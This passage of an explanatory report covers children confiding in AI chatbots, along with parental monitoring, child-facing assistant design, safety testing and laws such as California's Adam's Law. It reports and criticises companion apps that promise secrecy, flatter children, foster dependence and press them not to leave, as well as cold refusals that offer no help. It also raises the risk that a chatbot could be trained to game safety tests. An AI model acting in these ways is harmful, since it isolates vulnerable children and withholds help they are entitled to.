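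|---|---|---|
| Length | 14.9 minutes | 9.3 minutes |
| Words spoken by the parent | 1,597 | 994 |
| Parent's emotion-related words | 111 | 70 |
| Words spoken by the child | 370 | 165 |
| Child's emotion-related words | 19 | 10 |

Exchanges were longer with PACEE than with Doubao, but the figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that they were also emotionally deeper. Emotion-related words made up about 7% of what parents said in both conditions, and about 5% of what children said with PACEE, compared with 6% with Doubao. Children said more than twice as much with PACEE, which is useful when a parent struggles to get a 5-year-old to say anything.

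Parents found PACEE less tiring and less frustrating, though their confidence as parents didn't change. They acted on about 100 of its 513 pieces of live advice, most often when it suggested looking for a solution together or asking an open question. One father who seldom talked with his child found "How was your last performance?" more natural than the question he would have asked. A mother learned from the report that she kept interrupting.

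Some parents disliked glancing at the screen while their child was talking, and some thought they might lose the ability to find their own words. Several pointed out that PACEE cannot tell when a child is lying, for instance about being nervous. Parents also set limits, for example that PACEE should not press a child on subjects the family avoids. Although PACEE was meant for parents, 13 of the 16 children drew it as a friendly figure, and one girl drew it sitting on her head.

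The study took place in a single session, with a new gadget and situations the researchers had chosen. No child was upset about anything that had just happened, and nobody checked whether the children coped better the following week. The evaluation therefore shows that prompts can help parents through a coaching conversation, which is a reasonable first step. For children who confide in chatbots, the arrangement has the clear advantage that the parent hears everything the child says.

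### What parents of older children want to see

Few 15-year-olds would agree to discuss their feelings with a chatbot alongside a parent. Berkane and colleagues analysed Reddit posts and found that only 3% of those from parenting forums, about four posts, described using a chatbot with the child. They also cite a survey in which only a fifth of parents had talked with their child in the previous six months about how to use AI appropriately.

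Most parents of teenagers therefore have to decide how much of their child's chats to look at afterwards. Driscoll, Chen and colleagues interviewed 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18 for *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026). The researchers showed the parents up to 12 invented exchanges, each with a child's message and a chatbot's reply, and asked what worried them and what they would want to know.

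Twenty parents wanted an alert when something worrying came up. Thirteen wanted to read full conversations and eight wanted summaries, often in addition to alerts. Only one wanted to be present whenever the child asked such questions. Parents of younger children asked for full conversations more often, and parents of teenagers tended to prefer alerts alone.

The child's message often worried parents more than the chatbot's reply. Twenty parents thought at least one message might show harmful intentions, and many wanted the chatbot to ask why the child wanted to know before it answered or refused. One parent wanted to read whole conversations because they would show "where my child is coming from". Parents like this one want protection from bad answers, but they also want to hear what their child would have told them in person.

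The choice of exchanges probably increased the demand for alerts. Driscoll and colleagues had a language model write the examples, then kept those that four other parents found realistic but disagreed about. Most of the final 12 are about things like starting a fire, hacking an account or getting round a school's internet filter. Only a couple resemble confiding, including one in which a child tells the chatbot "I love you". A parent was content with a weekly summary for that one, so parents who want immediate alerts about a fire may not want them about a crush.

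The controls that Driscoll and colleagues describe were much cruder than these parents wanted. Google, Apple and Microsoft let parents block their chatbots or assistants, and Amazon let them limit time and content. Such settings determine whether a child can use a chatbot, but parents learn little from them about how the child is doing. OpenAI had announced alerts for parents of teenage ChatGPT users.

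### Privacy, and whether monitoring makes children say less

Many children turn to chatbots so that they won't be watched or judged, and a parent who reads the conversations takes that away. Most of the interviewed parents who raised this conflict between privacy and safety thought safety mattered more. Some planned to read less of the conversations as their children grew up, so that a teenager could ask for help with something sensitive without expecting a parent to see it.

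Showing parents a transcript of their child's chats can do most harm in families where the child already has good reason not to confide. It could reveal that a teenager is gay before he is ready to say so, or show a violent father what his daughter has written about him. Parental controls that assume every parent can safely read these chats would fail the children who most need somewhere else to turn.

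Monitoring could also lead children to tell their parents less. A 14-year-old who discovers that her mother has read about her crush may trust her less and move to an app her mother doesn't know about. Her mother, believing that the log shows her everything, may stop asking. But an alert might also start a conversation that neither would have begun, and a child in serious trouble may be relieved that somebody knows.

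It is unknown which effect is larger. Driscoll and colleagues interviewed no children, and they leave it to future research to find out whether monitoring makes children less willing to talk. They cite earlier work in which heavy restriction held back children's self-regulation and parental controls backfired by undermining their independence. This makes the risk plausible but doesn't show how large it is. The small study of whom adolescents confide in found that a warm relationship and time together made confiding easier, and monitoring provides neither.

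One proposed compromise makes privacy the default. A parent who wants to see more has to say why and for how long, and the child knows about any change. If an alert arrives, the parent has a short talk with the child, looks more closely if necessary, and goes back to seeing little once the problem is over. This is better than secret reading, partly because the parent doesn't have to hide what they know. But it relies on software to recognise trouble. The software may send an alert when a boy writes a murder story for English homework, but none when a girl calmly mentions every afternoon that she ate lunch alone.

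For that girl, an ordinary question from a parent is likely to achieve more than an alert. Berkane and colleagues advise parents to talk with teenagers about how they use chatbots and what they think of them instead of relying on monitoring. A father might show his daughter a chatbot's reply about a disagreement he had at work and ask whether she thinks it took his side too easily. She can disagree with the reply or with him without revealing anything from her own conversations. If she later wants to show him one of those, she can choose which.

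## Design choices for child-facing assistants

Parents usually don't see a chatbot's replies to their child, so they can't question them. Those replies depend on choices the company has already made about how the assistant talks, what it remembers, when it stops and whether it ever suggests talking to a person.

### Three replies to a ten-year-old

Suppose a ten-year-old boy tells an assistant that his best friend is moving to another city. His mother has just told him he'll soon make new friends, and he writes that he is never telling her anything again.

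A companion-like assistant might reply, "That's so unfair! She doesn't get you like I do. I'm not going anywhere, and you can tell me anything. What was the best day you two ever had?" This example is invented, but it resembles a real reply quoted in *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* by KORA, a project that tests AI products for child safety. When KORA had a program pose as a lonely ten-year-old, one popular app answered, "No judging, no leaving, ever. Secret's safe with me."

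A cold assistant might reply, "I am an AI and cannot help with emotional problems. Please contact a trusted adult." Such replies are common. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) tested 13 language models on questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. About 84% of the answers on self-harm were refusals without adequate guidance.

A supportive assistant that encourages children to talk to an adult might reply, "It's hard when your best friend moves away, and it makes sense that you're upset. I'm a computer program, so I've never had a friend, but I can help you work out what to do. Does your mum know how much you'll miss him? Before bed, you could tell her one thing you'll miss about him. If starting is the hard part, you could write the first sentence here and then go and find her."

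| What a good response includes | Companion-like | Cold | Supportive, with a bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Has only his words | Has only his words | Has only his words, but sends him to someone who can see his face |
| Naming | Offers "unfair", which judges his mother | Offers nothing | Offers "upset", and "miss" for the sadness under the anger |
| Accepting | Accepts his feeling and his view of his mother | Accepts neither | Accepts his feeling and leaves his view of her open |
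| Setting limits | Sets none | Refuses the whole subject | Keeps the talk short |
| Modelling | Pretends to be a loyal friend | Has nothing to model | Admits that it has nothing to model |
| Solving | Asks for more talk | Names no particular person or step | Suggests one small step for tonight |
| Following up | Only if he comes back to the app | None | Leaves this to his mother |
| Repairing | Deepens the quarrel | Leaves the quarrel as it was | Gives him a way back to her |

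The cold reply is less harmful than it looks, because it leaves the boy no angrier with his mother than he was, but he may try another app. The bridge reply depends on a guess that his mother was clumsy and not cruel. The table compares only what the replies contain, not how a real boy would react to them, and he might well like the companion-like one best.

### What companies offer minors

Character.AI made the most drastic change, announcing in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower that limit over the following weeks, according to Fortune (2025). The Australian eSafety Commissioner notes that teenagers can still make videos and stories on the platform, and that parents can see reports on their child's activity. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens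 engaged* describes one replacement, in which users choose how the characters and plot develop.

Banning minors makes other design choices unnecessary by removing the conversation, but it works only if the company knows who is under 18. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes early doubts about the planned age checks. KORA's testers later received a promise of a secret, never-ending bond from Character.AI, but they entered a child's age only where an app's sign-up required it, so their test doesn't show whether the ban works. A ban also can't stop a 15-year-old from taking a worry to an assistant instead, where most confiding already happens.

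OpenAI still lets teenagers chat with ChatGPT but has changed the rules for those conversations. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out principles for users aged 13 to 17, such as encouraging offline relationships and neither talking down to teenagers nor treating them as adults. In January 2026 the company began to estimate which accounts belong to minors. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that the signals include how long the account has existed, the times of day it is used and the user's stated age. If a user's age is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the under-18 settings, which an adult can undo by confirming their age with a selfie.

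In August 2026 these measures became ChatGPT for Teens, a mode that turns on automatically for accounts that seem to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promises a chatbot that avoids romantic talk, does not foster emotional dependence, does not claim to have feelings and reminds users to take breaks. Earlier protections mostly concerned dangerous content and romantic role-play, but the new rules also cover what sort of relationship a teenager can have with an assistant.

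Talking toys rely on much cruder safeguards, such as age labels. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, found that some makers label cuddly, colourful AI toys as suitable for ages 13 and over but show children aged 3 to 8 in their advertising, so parents get conflicting information about who the toys are for.

The most detailed outside test of OpenAI's promises is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026. Adults using teen accounts sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the new mode launched and half after. The institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the new mode. The institute also did not measure how closely its raters agreed.

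### Sounding like a friend

A warm, personal voice may get a reluctant child talking, and most of the 11- to 15-year-olds in the experiment by Kim and colleagues preferred it. But children may come to depend on it, particularly those who get little warmth at home.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, collected 253 Character.AI conversations from 11 people aged 13 to 21 and showed excerpts to eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology. Many of these adults saw value in a private outlet for a young person with nobody to confide in. They wanted the chatbot to show care while keeping some emotional distance, without pretending that the affection was mutual. These are informed opinions about transcripts, and the young people in the conversations did not say what they thought of the advice.

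OpenAI adopted a similar aim. Allison Mishkin told Fortune (2026) that its researchers had listed the cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the result with 168 prompts that treated ChatGPT like a person, and found that the replies were mostly the same before and after the launch. When asked for its favourite colour, ChatGPT replied "Probably deep blue", with a heart. Both versions replied "You don't have to stop talking to me" when a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much.

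Torney and Radesky point out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that teenagers can select a "friendly" style and turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. A company that tells its model not to encourage attachment undermines that instruction by giving teenagers a setting for more warmth.

Removing the friendly voice may not make a chatbot much safer, however. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* describes KORA's comparison of 32 language models across 25 kinds of risk. How well a model avoided sounding human accounted for only about 1% of the differences in overall safety scores. Those scores cover risks from cheating on homework to hate speech, so the result is weak evidence about dependence in particular. When KORA tested 11 whole apps, how much an app flattered users predicted its safety better than any other behaviour it examined. This fits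 the experiments with adults in which agreement, rather than warmth, made people less willing to apologise. A company that has to choose should probably deal with flattery first.

### Memory and characters

A chatbot with memory can ask a boy the following week how his goodbye to a friend went, as a parent would. It could also detect when a child sends the same sad message every evening, which worried the experts in Yu's study more than a single sad message did. An assistant that starts afresh each time cannot do this.

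The objections to letting an assistant remember past conversations are that memory makes it seem to care and that it leaves a record. *Designing Mental-Health Chatbots for Indian Adolescents* (2025) reports that adolescents called anonymity essential and said that requests for a phone number or email address put them off. OpenAI lets parents turn off ChatGPT's memory, but doing so to protect a child's privacy also prevents it from following up on what the child said in earlier conversations.

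Deciding what an assistant should delete from its memory is just as difficult. A tester using a 13-year-old's account told ChatGPT about going three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages. When the tester then claimed to have been joking, ChatGPT deleted the disclosures from its memory, although it still recommended talking to an adult. Any child should be able to delete a mention of a crush, but a company could keep signs of psychosis for a limited time if it told the child beforehand. None of the tests in this section compared children's experience with memory on and off, so whether memory does more good than harm is a matter of judgment.

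A child may not know what sort of person a chatbot character is meant to be. Parents and experts in Yu's study suggested film-style age ratings and a card listing each character's age, values and likely behaviour. They also proposed a neutral "lobby" character, which would appear after an intense conversation, ask how it went and help the young person reflect. The lobby character could interrupt a long role-play, but it would also give the child another chatbot to talk to.

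### Ending a conversation

When users said goodbye, the companion apps in De Freitas's study often pressed them to stay. Few people would defend that, but it is harder to say how an assistant should end a conversation.

The adults in Yu's study disliked blunt refusals, which might frustrate teenagers or send them to another app. They preferred *soft stops*, which redirect the conversation without breaking its flow. In one participant's example, a character in a romantic scene remembers his honour and leaves the room. That might keep a teenager from looking for an app with weaker safeguards, but the boundary is part of the story, so it doesn't remind her that she is talking to software. For an upset child, it is probably better to end by suggesting a next step outside the chat, as in the reply that sent the boy to his mother.

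Time limits are easy to get wrong. Testers of ChatGPT for Teens saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats with more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions spread over several chats, so the reminders seem to depend on the length of a chat rather than the total time spent. Parents can block the app for set hours, but a teenager can reopen it by changing the device's time zone. Even a limit that worked could cut off a frightened child at midnight. It would need an exception for emergencies, which some children would learn to exploit.

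Counting questions is a poor guide to whether a chatbot is prolonging a conversation. Before the launch, almost every ChatGPT reply to the crisis prompts contained a question, such as whether the teenager felt faint, but afterwards only 13% did. The questions that disappeared were often safety checks, while invitations to continue remained. In a conversation about psychosis, one reply ended, "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing." The experts in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) also wanted chatbots to ask about a young person's situation before giving advice. Questions that establish whether a child is safe justify a longer chat, unlike questions such as "What was the best day you two ever had?"

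### Suggesting a trusted adult

How often a model suggested talking to a parent, teacher or other trusted adult was the best predictor of safety in KORA's test of language models, accounting for about 77% of the differences in overall scores. Part of this link may be circular, since a judge looking for safe replies is likely to reward such suggestions. The same behaviour predicted safety less well in KORA's test of whole apps.

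Suggesting an adult every time can also backfire. Psychiatrists judged that none of the Youth AI Safety Institute's 30 prompts about ADHD called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT offered one in 27 cases. Children who see the same advice in every reply may stop reading it before they need it. On the 201 mental health prompts that did call for help, the share of ChatGPT's replies that encouraged talking to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94% after the launch, while the share that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%. A parent is usually the right person to help a child whose friend is moving away, but a suicidal teenager may need both a trusted adult and a hotline.

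The wording of a referral matters too. An expert in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* recommended offering some affirmation along with the resources, so that young people feel supported. A participant in Yu's study suggested thanking the young person for sharing, asking whether they had ever talked to an important adult or friend about it, and offering ways to start. "Tell a trusted adult" leaves a ten-year-old to decide whom to tell, when and how, which are often the hard parts.

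Many children will refuse when a chatbot suggests seeking help from other people. *SAFE-Teen* tested 18 chatbots with simulated teenagers who sometimes declined outside help. It ran each chatbot with and without an instruction that the user was 13 to 17 and needed encouragement to seek support from people. Without the instruction, a teenager's refusal raised the rate of failures on emotional dependence by 17.6 percentage points, with 17 of the 18 chatbots doing worse, compared with a rise of only 1.6 points when the instruction was included. Some models save the text they generate before replying, and the teenager's refusal often appeared in this text as the reason to drop the subject.

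If a child refuses to talk to the person an assistant suggests, dropping the subject is polite, and pressing may end the conversation. The assistant could accept the refusal, ask whether someone else would be easier to talk to, and raise the subject once more before the conversation ends, much as a parent would let it rest and come back to it.

With the instruction, failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but much of the improvement was in replies that only partly met the standard, which rose from 42% to 67%. Replies that fully met it rose from about 4% to 18%. Failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. Companies can apparently stop a chatbot from claiming to be a child's best friend far more easily than they can get it to recognise such signs.

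### When the parent is the problem

If the boy's mother hit him whenever he cried, the bridge reply would be dangerous. Arif and colleagues looked at 65 answers to questions in which a parent or relative might be causing the harm. Of these, 24.6% suggested telling an unsuitable family member, and only 30.8% explicitly named an outside or uninvolved adult. The sample is small, probably five questions answered by 13 models, but even one answer that sends a child to the wrong person could put that child at risk.

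One remedy is for the assistant to ask "Who do you feel safe talking to?" before suggesting anyone, so that a child can leave out a violent father without accusing him. It could also suggest two options, one of them outside the home, such as a teacher or a helpline. But an assistant that treats every cross parent as a danger would teach ordinary children to distrust their families, as the companion-like reply did. The assistant should probably ask this whenever a child seems afraid of someone at home, and it can still suggest telling a parent in cases like the friend who is moving away.

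The experts Yu interviewed wanted to reserve alerts to parents for crises such as suicidal thoughts, partly because some parents overreact, but many parents also wanted to hear about sex, drugs and bullying. When the Youth AI Safety Institute set up more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, no alert arrived. OpenAI responded that parent and teen accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the test accounts had not been linked that long.

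The institute treated the lack of an alert as a failure. But one of its fictional teenagers, 14-year-old Amara, lived with an abusive father after her mother's death and told ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. A working alert would have gone to him. Companies could let a teenager and a school or doctor name a second contact in advance. The school program Alongside avoids part of the problem by alerting school staff.

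### Fitting the reply to the child's age

Jayathilake and Ma argue that using one design for all ages is riskiest for the youngest children. In the studies they reviewed, children under about 7 largely lacked the ability to enjoy a chatbot's company while remembering that it is a machine, and children between about 7 and 11 had it only partly. A single sentence saying that the chatbot is a computer program may therefore be enough for a teenager but mean little to a five-year-old with a talking toy.

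Models can adapt their answers to children when they are given signs of the user's age. Arif and colleagues compared answers to the same 500 questions with no sign of a child, with wording that suggested one, and with an instruction that the user was 7 to 11. On a scale of 1 to 5, scored by another model, the hints raised the average by about 0.9 points and the stated age raised it by about 1.7. This is partly because the scoring always assumed a young reader, so models given no sign of a child lost points for writing to an adult. KORA also found a gain when it gave models the child's age, averaging 26 points out of 100 overall but only 14 in psychological and emotional safety.

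In *Ask Me Anything*, Vahedian Movahed and Martin (2025) describe a chatbot they built in 2023 that discussed only astronomy, dinosaurs and shoes, and adjusted its answers to one of three age ranges between 7 and 14. The first version drifted off topic after repeated questions, so they switched to another model. Then 63 pupils used the chatbot for three to ten minutes each. The pupils generally trusted it, and some first tested it with questions they could already answer. The study did not compare it with a version without the age setting. A chatbot with such restricted topics is unlikely to become a child's confidant, but it cannot support a child who is upset.

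ChatGPT for Teens seems to adjust less for age than its rules imply. The Youth AI Safety Institute detected no difference between accounts registered to 13-year-olds and to 17-year-olds. After the launch, replies became about half as long but harder to read, rising from roughly an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade level on matched mental health prompts. Testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, in which they mentioned middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but never switched to the teen mode.

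Better age detection would require studying more closely what children type and when. Driscoll and colleagues suggest recording a broad stage of development instead of a date of birth, and showing it on screen so that parents can correct it. A broad stage would be enough to simplify a reply, though a child who has lied about her age would have no reason to correct the stage shown.

### What the safety tests measure

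Most tests of products for minors are simulations in which a language model plays a child, the product replies, and a second model scores the conversation against a list of rules. KORA's apps test used each product through its normal screens and default settings, covering 26 kinds of risk at ages 10 to 12 and 13 to 17. It also checked 22 product features, such as sign-up and account settings. Of 1,144 conversations, 47% failed. Some audits use people instead. For ParentsTogether Action (2025), adult researchers spent 50 hours talking to Character.AI's chatbots before the ban.

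Simulation lets researchers repeat a dangerous conversation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, without exposing a child to it. The results depend heavily on the model that scores the replies. In *SAFE-Teen*, clinicians and the scoring model agreed reasonably well on which replies failed (0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but the check covered only 58 cases. A company could also train its chatbot to pass the test by mentioning a trusted adult in every reply.

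These tests measure whether a reply encourages dependence, which is useful to know, but not whether a child becomes dependent. KORA acknowledges that its short conversations miss a bond that builds over weeks, and the conversations in *SAFE-Teen* had at most 20 exchanges. The tests also don't measure later self-regulation, such as whether a child can calm down alone a month on, because the children are simulated.

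### A trial that would measure learning

Such a trial could recruit about 1,500 children aged 10 to 12, an age at which some already confide in chatbots and many still go to a parent first. Researchers would ask the children and their parents beforehand how much the child confided at home, so that families who were already distant did not distort the result. They would then assign each child by lot to one of three assistants, all built on the same model:

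- a bridge assistant, which answers feelings as the third reply to the boy did;
- a friendly assistant, which uses a warm personal voice and lets the child talk for as long as she likes, but does not flatter, promise secrecy or discourage goodbyes;
- a task assistant, which helps with homework and answers a feeling with one kind sentence and a suggestion to talk to someone.

Comparing the bridge assistant with the task assistant would show whether emotional help adds anything, and comparing it with the friendly assistant would show whether the design matters. A group with no chatbot would give a cleaner comparison, but few families could avoid chatbots for the whole study.

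The studies of calming devices and of agreeable chatbots found differences of about 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations. A trial of different assistants would need about 390 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, or about 490 if one in five drops out. Children in the same class would compare assistants, and randomly assigning whole classes to prevent this would require many more children.

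The children would use the assistant for six months, much longer than the three or four weeks of the trials with adults. Researchers would then switch it off for a month and measure the main outcome during that month. Teachers who did not know which assistant a child had used would rate how she handled setbacks, and each child would face a mild disappointment at school while an observer timed how long she took to recover. Teachers would rate the children again a year after the start to see whether any difference lasted.

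To measure displacement, the researchers would also ask child and parent to note separately each evening, for one week every other month, what had upset the child. They would then count how many of her worries the parent knew about. To measure dependence, they would record how often she tried to open the assistant during the month without it, whether her sleep or mood suffered, and whether she turned to a person, another chatbot or nobody. Hours of use alone would be a poor measure of dependence, because a child can use an assistant daily for fractions without depending on it for comfort.

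Some children would use ChatGPT on their own phones during the trial, which would make the groups more alike and could hide a real effect. With the family's consent, researchers would log which apps each child opened to measure how often this happened. Clinicians would review signs of danger throughout and could stop the trial, and each child would choose at the start which adult the clinicians should contact.

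If children with the bridge assistant had coped better than the task group during the month without it, and their parents had known at least as much about their worries, the assistant would have added to what parents teach. If the children had seemed calmer for six months and then coped worse without it, they would have been relying on the assistant to calm them.

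## Laws and professional guidance

Companies have so far made most of these design choices themselves. Legislators began to limit them in 2025, mostly after teenagers who had confided in chatbots died by suicide. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of one bill cites a Florida teenager who died after apparent encouragement from a chatbot. California named a later law after Adam Raine, a teenager from the state who died in 2025. ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, six times as often as he did, according to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026), who co-wrote the law. Other families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's design contributed to suicides.

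These deaths help explain why most rules deal first with suicide and sexual content. Fewer rules apply to a child who tells a chatbot about every quarrel but is never in danger.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots, including some assistants | Suicide protocol; reminders and limits on sexual content for known minors | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
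| California, SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | The same chatbots, with most duties only for companies that admit children | Age checks, time limits, limits on flattery and claimed feelings, audits | Up to $15,000 per child for an intentional violation; families can also sue | Signed on 10 September 2026; most duties start on 1 July 2027 |
| New York's companion law | AI companions | Respond to signs of suicide risk; recurring reminders | The state attorney general enforces it | In force |
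| Australia's codes on age-restricted material | Certain online services, including chatbots and companions | Keep children from pornography, self-harm and similar material | Up to A$54.6 million | In force since 9 March 2026 |
| UK Online Safety Act | Chatbots that connect users, search several websites or can produce pornography | Protect children from harmful content; strict age checks for pornography | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | In force |
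| EU AI Act, ban on exploiting age | AI systems in the EU | No exploiting a person's age in ways likely to cause significant harm | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | In force since February 2025 |

### Bans and age limits

On 13 October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 and vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. The vetoed bill would have stopped companies from offering children any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or have sexual conversations with them. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025) notes that senators had already narrowed the bill to the worst behaviour. Newsom still thought it might amount to a ban on children's use of conversational bots, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). His concern was reasonable, because nobody can guarantee what a language model will write and a cautious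 company might have complied by excluding children altogether.

Adam's Law could lead some companies to bar minors. A company that keeps minors out only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so, while one that admits them also has to provide time limits, parental controls, risk assessments and, eventually, audits (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The maker of a small app may decide that admitting teenagers isn't worth the extra work.

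Apps will mostly check ages using a signal from the phone's operating system, which asks for the user's age when someone sets up an account. For chatbots in a web browser, the rules that California's attorney general proposed in May 2026 would allow a facial age estimate or an identity document, but not the user's own claim about their age. A company can skip the check if it treats every user as a child. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law also requires companies to estimate users' ages, and it covers any conversational AI service open to the public.

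The GUARD Act, introduced in the U.S. Senate in October 2025, would block minors from AI companions and restrict emotionally manipulative design (American Institute for Boys and Men, 2025). When California's legislature passed Adam's Law at the end of August 2026, State Senator Steve Padilla, a co-author, still accused the federal government of leaving a "regulatory void" (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *A Victory for Children*).

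In June 2026 the British government announced that it would bar under-18s from "romantic companion" chatbots and restrict "similar intimate functionalities" on other chatbots. In *Intimate Functionality* (2026), Andrew McStay, who studies technologies that respond to emotion at Bangor University, argues that the plan targets the wrong danger. In a survey he and a colleague ran of 1,009 British teenagers who used AI for companionship, 78% used ChatGPT and only about 5% gave romance or sex as a reason. A ban on romantic apps would affect almost none of their confiding. Banning sexual role-play may still be worthwhile, but it would do little about dependence on an assistant that is always kind.

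The main objection to broader bans is that they cut off children who have nobody else to talk to. Internet Matters found that some British children use chatbots because they have nobody else. *Me, myself and AI: Young people and AI companion use in the UK* (2025), a report from the think tank Autonomy, cites early research suggesting that companions can comfort users who might otherwise lack support, as well as studies that warn of dependency and distorted ideas of relationships. The strength of the objection depends on what the ban covers. A teenager who loses Character.AI can take the same worry to ChatGPT, so a ban on companion apps cuts off fewer children than it seems to, and protects fewer. A ban on every chatbot capable of sympathy would remove that alternative too. None of the studies in the earlier sections followed children who lost access to a chatbot to see whether they turned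 to a person, another app or nobody. Character.AI's withdrawal of open-ended chat from minors in 2025 gave researchers a chance to study this.

Other rules leave the chatbot available but restrict what it may show a child. Australia's codes cover pornography, self-harm, disordered eating, suicidal ideation and violence. They do not list controlling behaviour by a chatbot, although *From homework to heartache*, a summary of research by the Australian regulator eSafety, includes it among the potentially harmful interactions that a fifth of young users had experienced. Britain's Online Safety Act has a larger gap. *AI chatbots and online regulation*, published by the communications regulator Ofcom, explains that the act does not apply to a chatbot that talks only with its user, does not search several websites and cannot generate pornography. A companion app could therefore tell a child that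 nobody else understands her without coming under the act. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) reports that Ofcom's January 2026 investigation of the companion service Novi concerned age checks for pornography.

### Reminders that the listener is a machine

California's SB 243 requires a company that knows a user is a minor to disclose that the chatbot is AI. At least every three hours in a continuing conversation, the company must remind the user of this and suggest a break. New York's law, as McStay describes it, calls for repeated notices that the companion is software without human feelings. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use.

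In *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, Zavaleta-Monestel, Arguedas-Chacón and colleagues (2026) doubt that such notices do much for a distressed adolescent awake late at night. They argue that knowing a chatbot is artificial does not reliably remove its emotional influence. Their article is an editorial, but research supports their argument. Some children treat a chatbot as a companion while knowing that it is a program, and a flattering reply swayed Cheng's adult participants just as much when they thought an AI had written it. A child who confides in a chatbot for ten minutes at bedtime would also not see the three-hour notice.

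Reminders may still correct a mistaken belief. In McStay's survey, 77% of the teenage users knew that AI cannot feel, and the rest were wrong or unsure. Younger children probably need the correction more, though on-screen text is a poor way to give it to a five-year-old. Reminders may work better as part of how the chatbot talks, since the children in Kim's experiment felt less close to the chatbot with the transparent style. Reminders would still not stop a chatbot from giving one-sided advice.

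Adam's Law will replace the three-hour rule with periodic notices in language a child can understand. The law removes SB 243's special rules for minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its own notices do not become compulsory until 1 July. For those six months, California companies will apparently have no duty under either law to remind a child to take a break.

### Limits on features that build attachment

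An early version of California's SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, according to an analysis by the state's Senate Judiciary Committee. The final law contains neither rule. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called the final law "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*.

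Adam's Law goes much further, and it comes closer than any other measure described here to regulating children's emotional relationship with a chatbot. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to take reasonable measures to keep a chatbot from doing any of the following with a child:

- claiming to be conscious or human, or to have emotions;
- expressing romantic interest;
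- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship;
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support;
- using praise or flattery out of proportion to the context;
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often;
- discouraging the child from taking health or safety concerns to a suitable adult;
- encouraging the child to hide the chats or get round parental controls.

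The third rule is aimed at claims like the invented reply to the ten-year-old whose friend was moving away, "She doesn't get you like I do". The reply to the girl left out at lunch, "A real friend wouldn't treat you like that", would probably be lawful, because it takes her side without praising her or claiming a bond. Yet this sort of agreement made adults less willing to apologise. In April 2026 Wicks's office described the bill as a measure against sycophancy, but the final wording covers only praise and flattery.

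The law also gives companies little reason to choose a supportive reply over a cold one. An assistant that answers "I am an AI and cannot help with emotional problems" breaks none of the rules above. If it asks the boy what he will miss about his friend, a cautious lawyer might conclude that it is encouraging him to rely on it. Companies must also keep a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child's mental health unless it is a regulated medical device. Coaching programs such as Alongside, if the law covers them, may have to show that helping a pupil deal with embarrassment is not treatment. The list bars chatbots from discouraging a child from talking to an adult about health or safety, but it does not require them to suggest talking to a parent about an ordinary quarrel.

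Some protections are default settings that only a parent with a linked account can change. The chatbot will not carry memories from one conversation to another or send push notifications, and a child can use it for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. Children aged 16 and 17 can reopen old conversations as long as the company does not use them to build a lasting profile. For younger children, the memory default makes the chatbot seem less like a friend, but it also prevents the chatbot from following up on earlier conversations, such as by asking how a test went. The law allows a chatbot to remember what it needs to keep a child safe, which might include the same sad message sent every evening. The time limits have no explicit exception for a child in distress.

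These rules could cover most of the chatbots that children confide in. Both California laws define a companion chatbot by what it can do, including whether it is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" over repeated conversations. Eichen and Leong expect this to include some general-purpose chatbots. OpenAI publicly supported Adam's Law. SB 243's full definition, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), excludes voice-controlled speakers only if they neither sustain a relationship with the user nor tend to provoke emotion. A talking bear that remembers a four-year-old's name might therefore count as a companion chatbot, though a court may have to decide.

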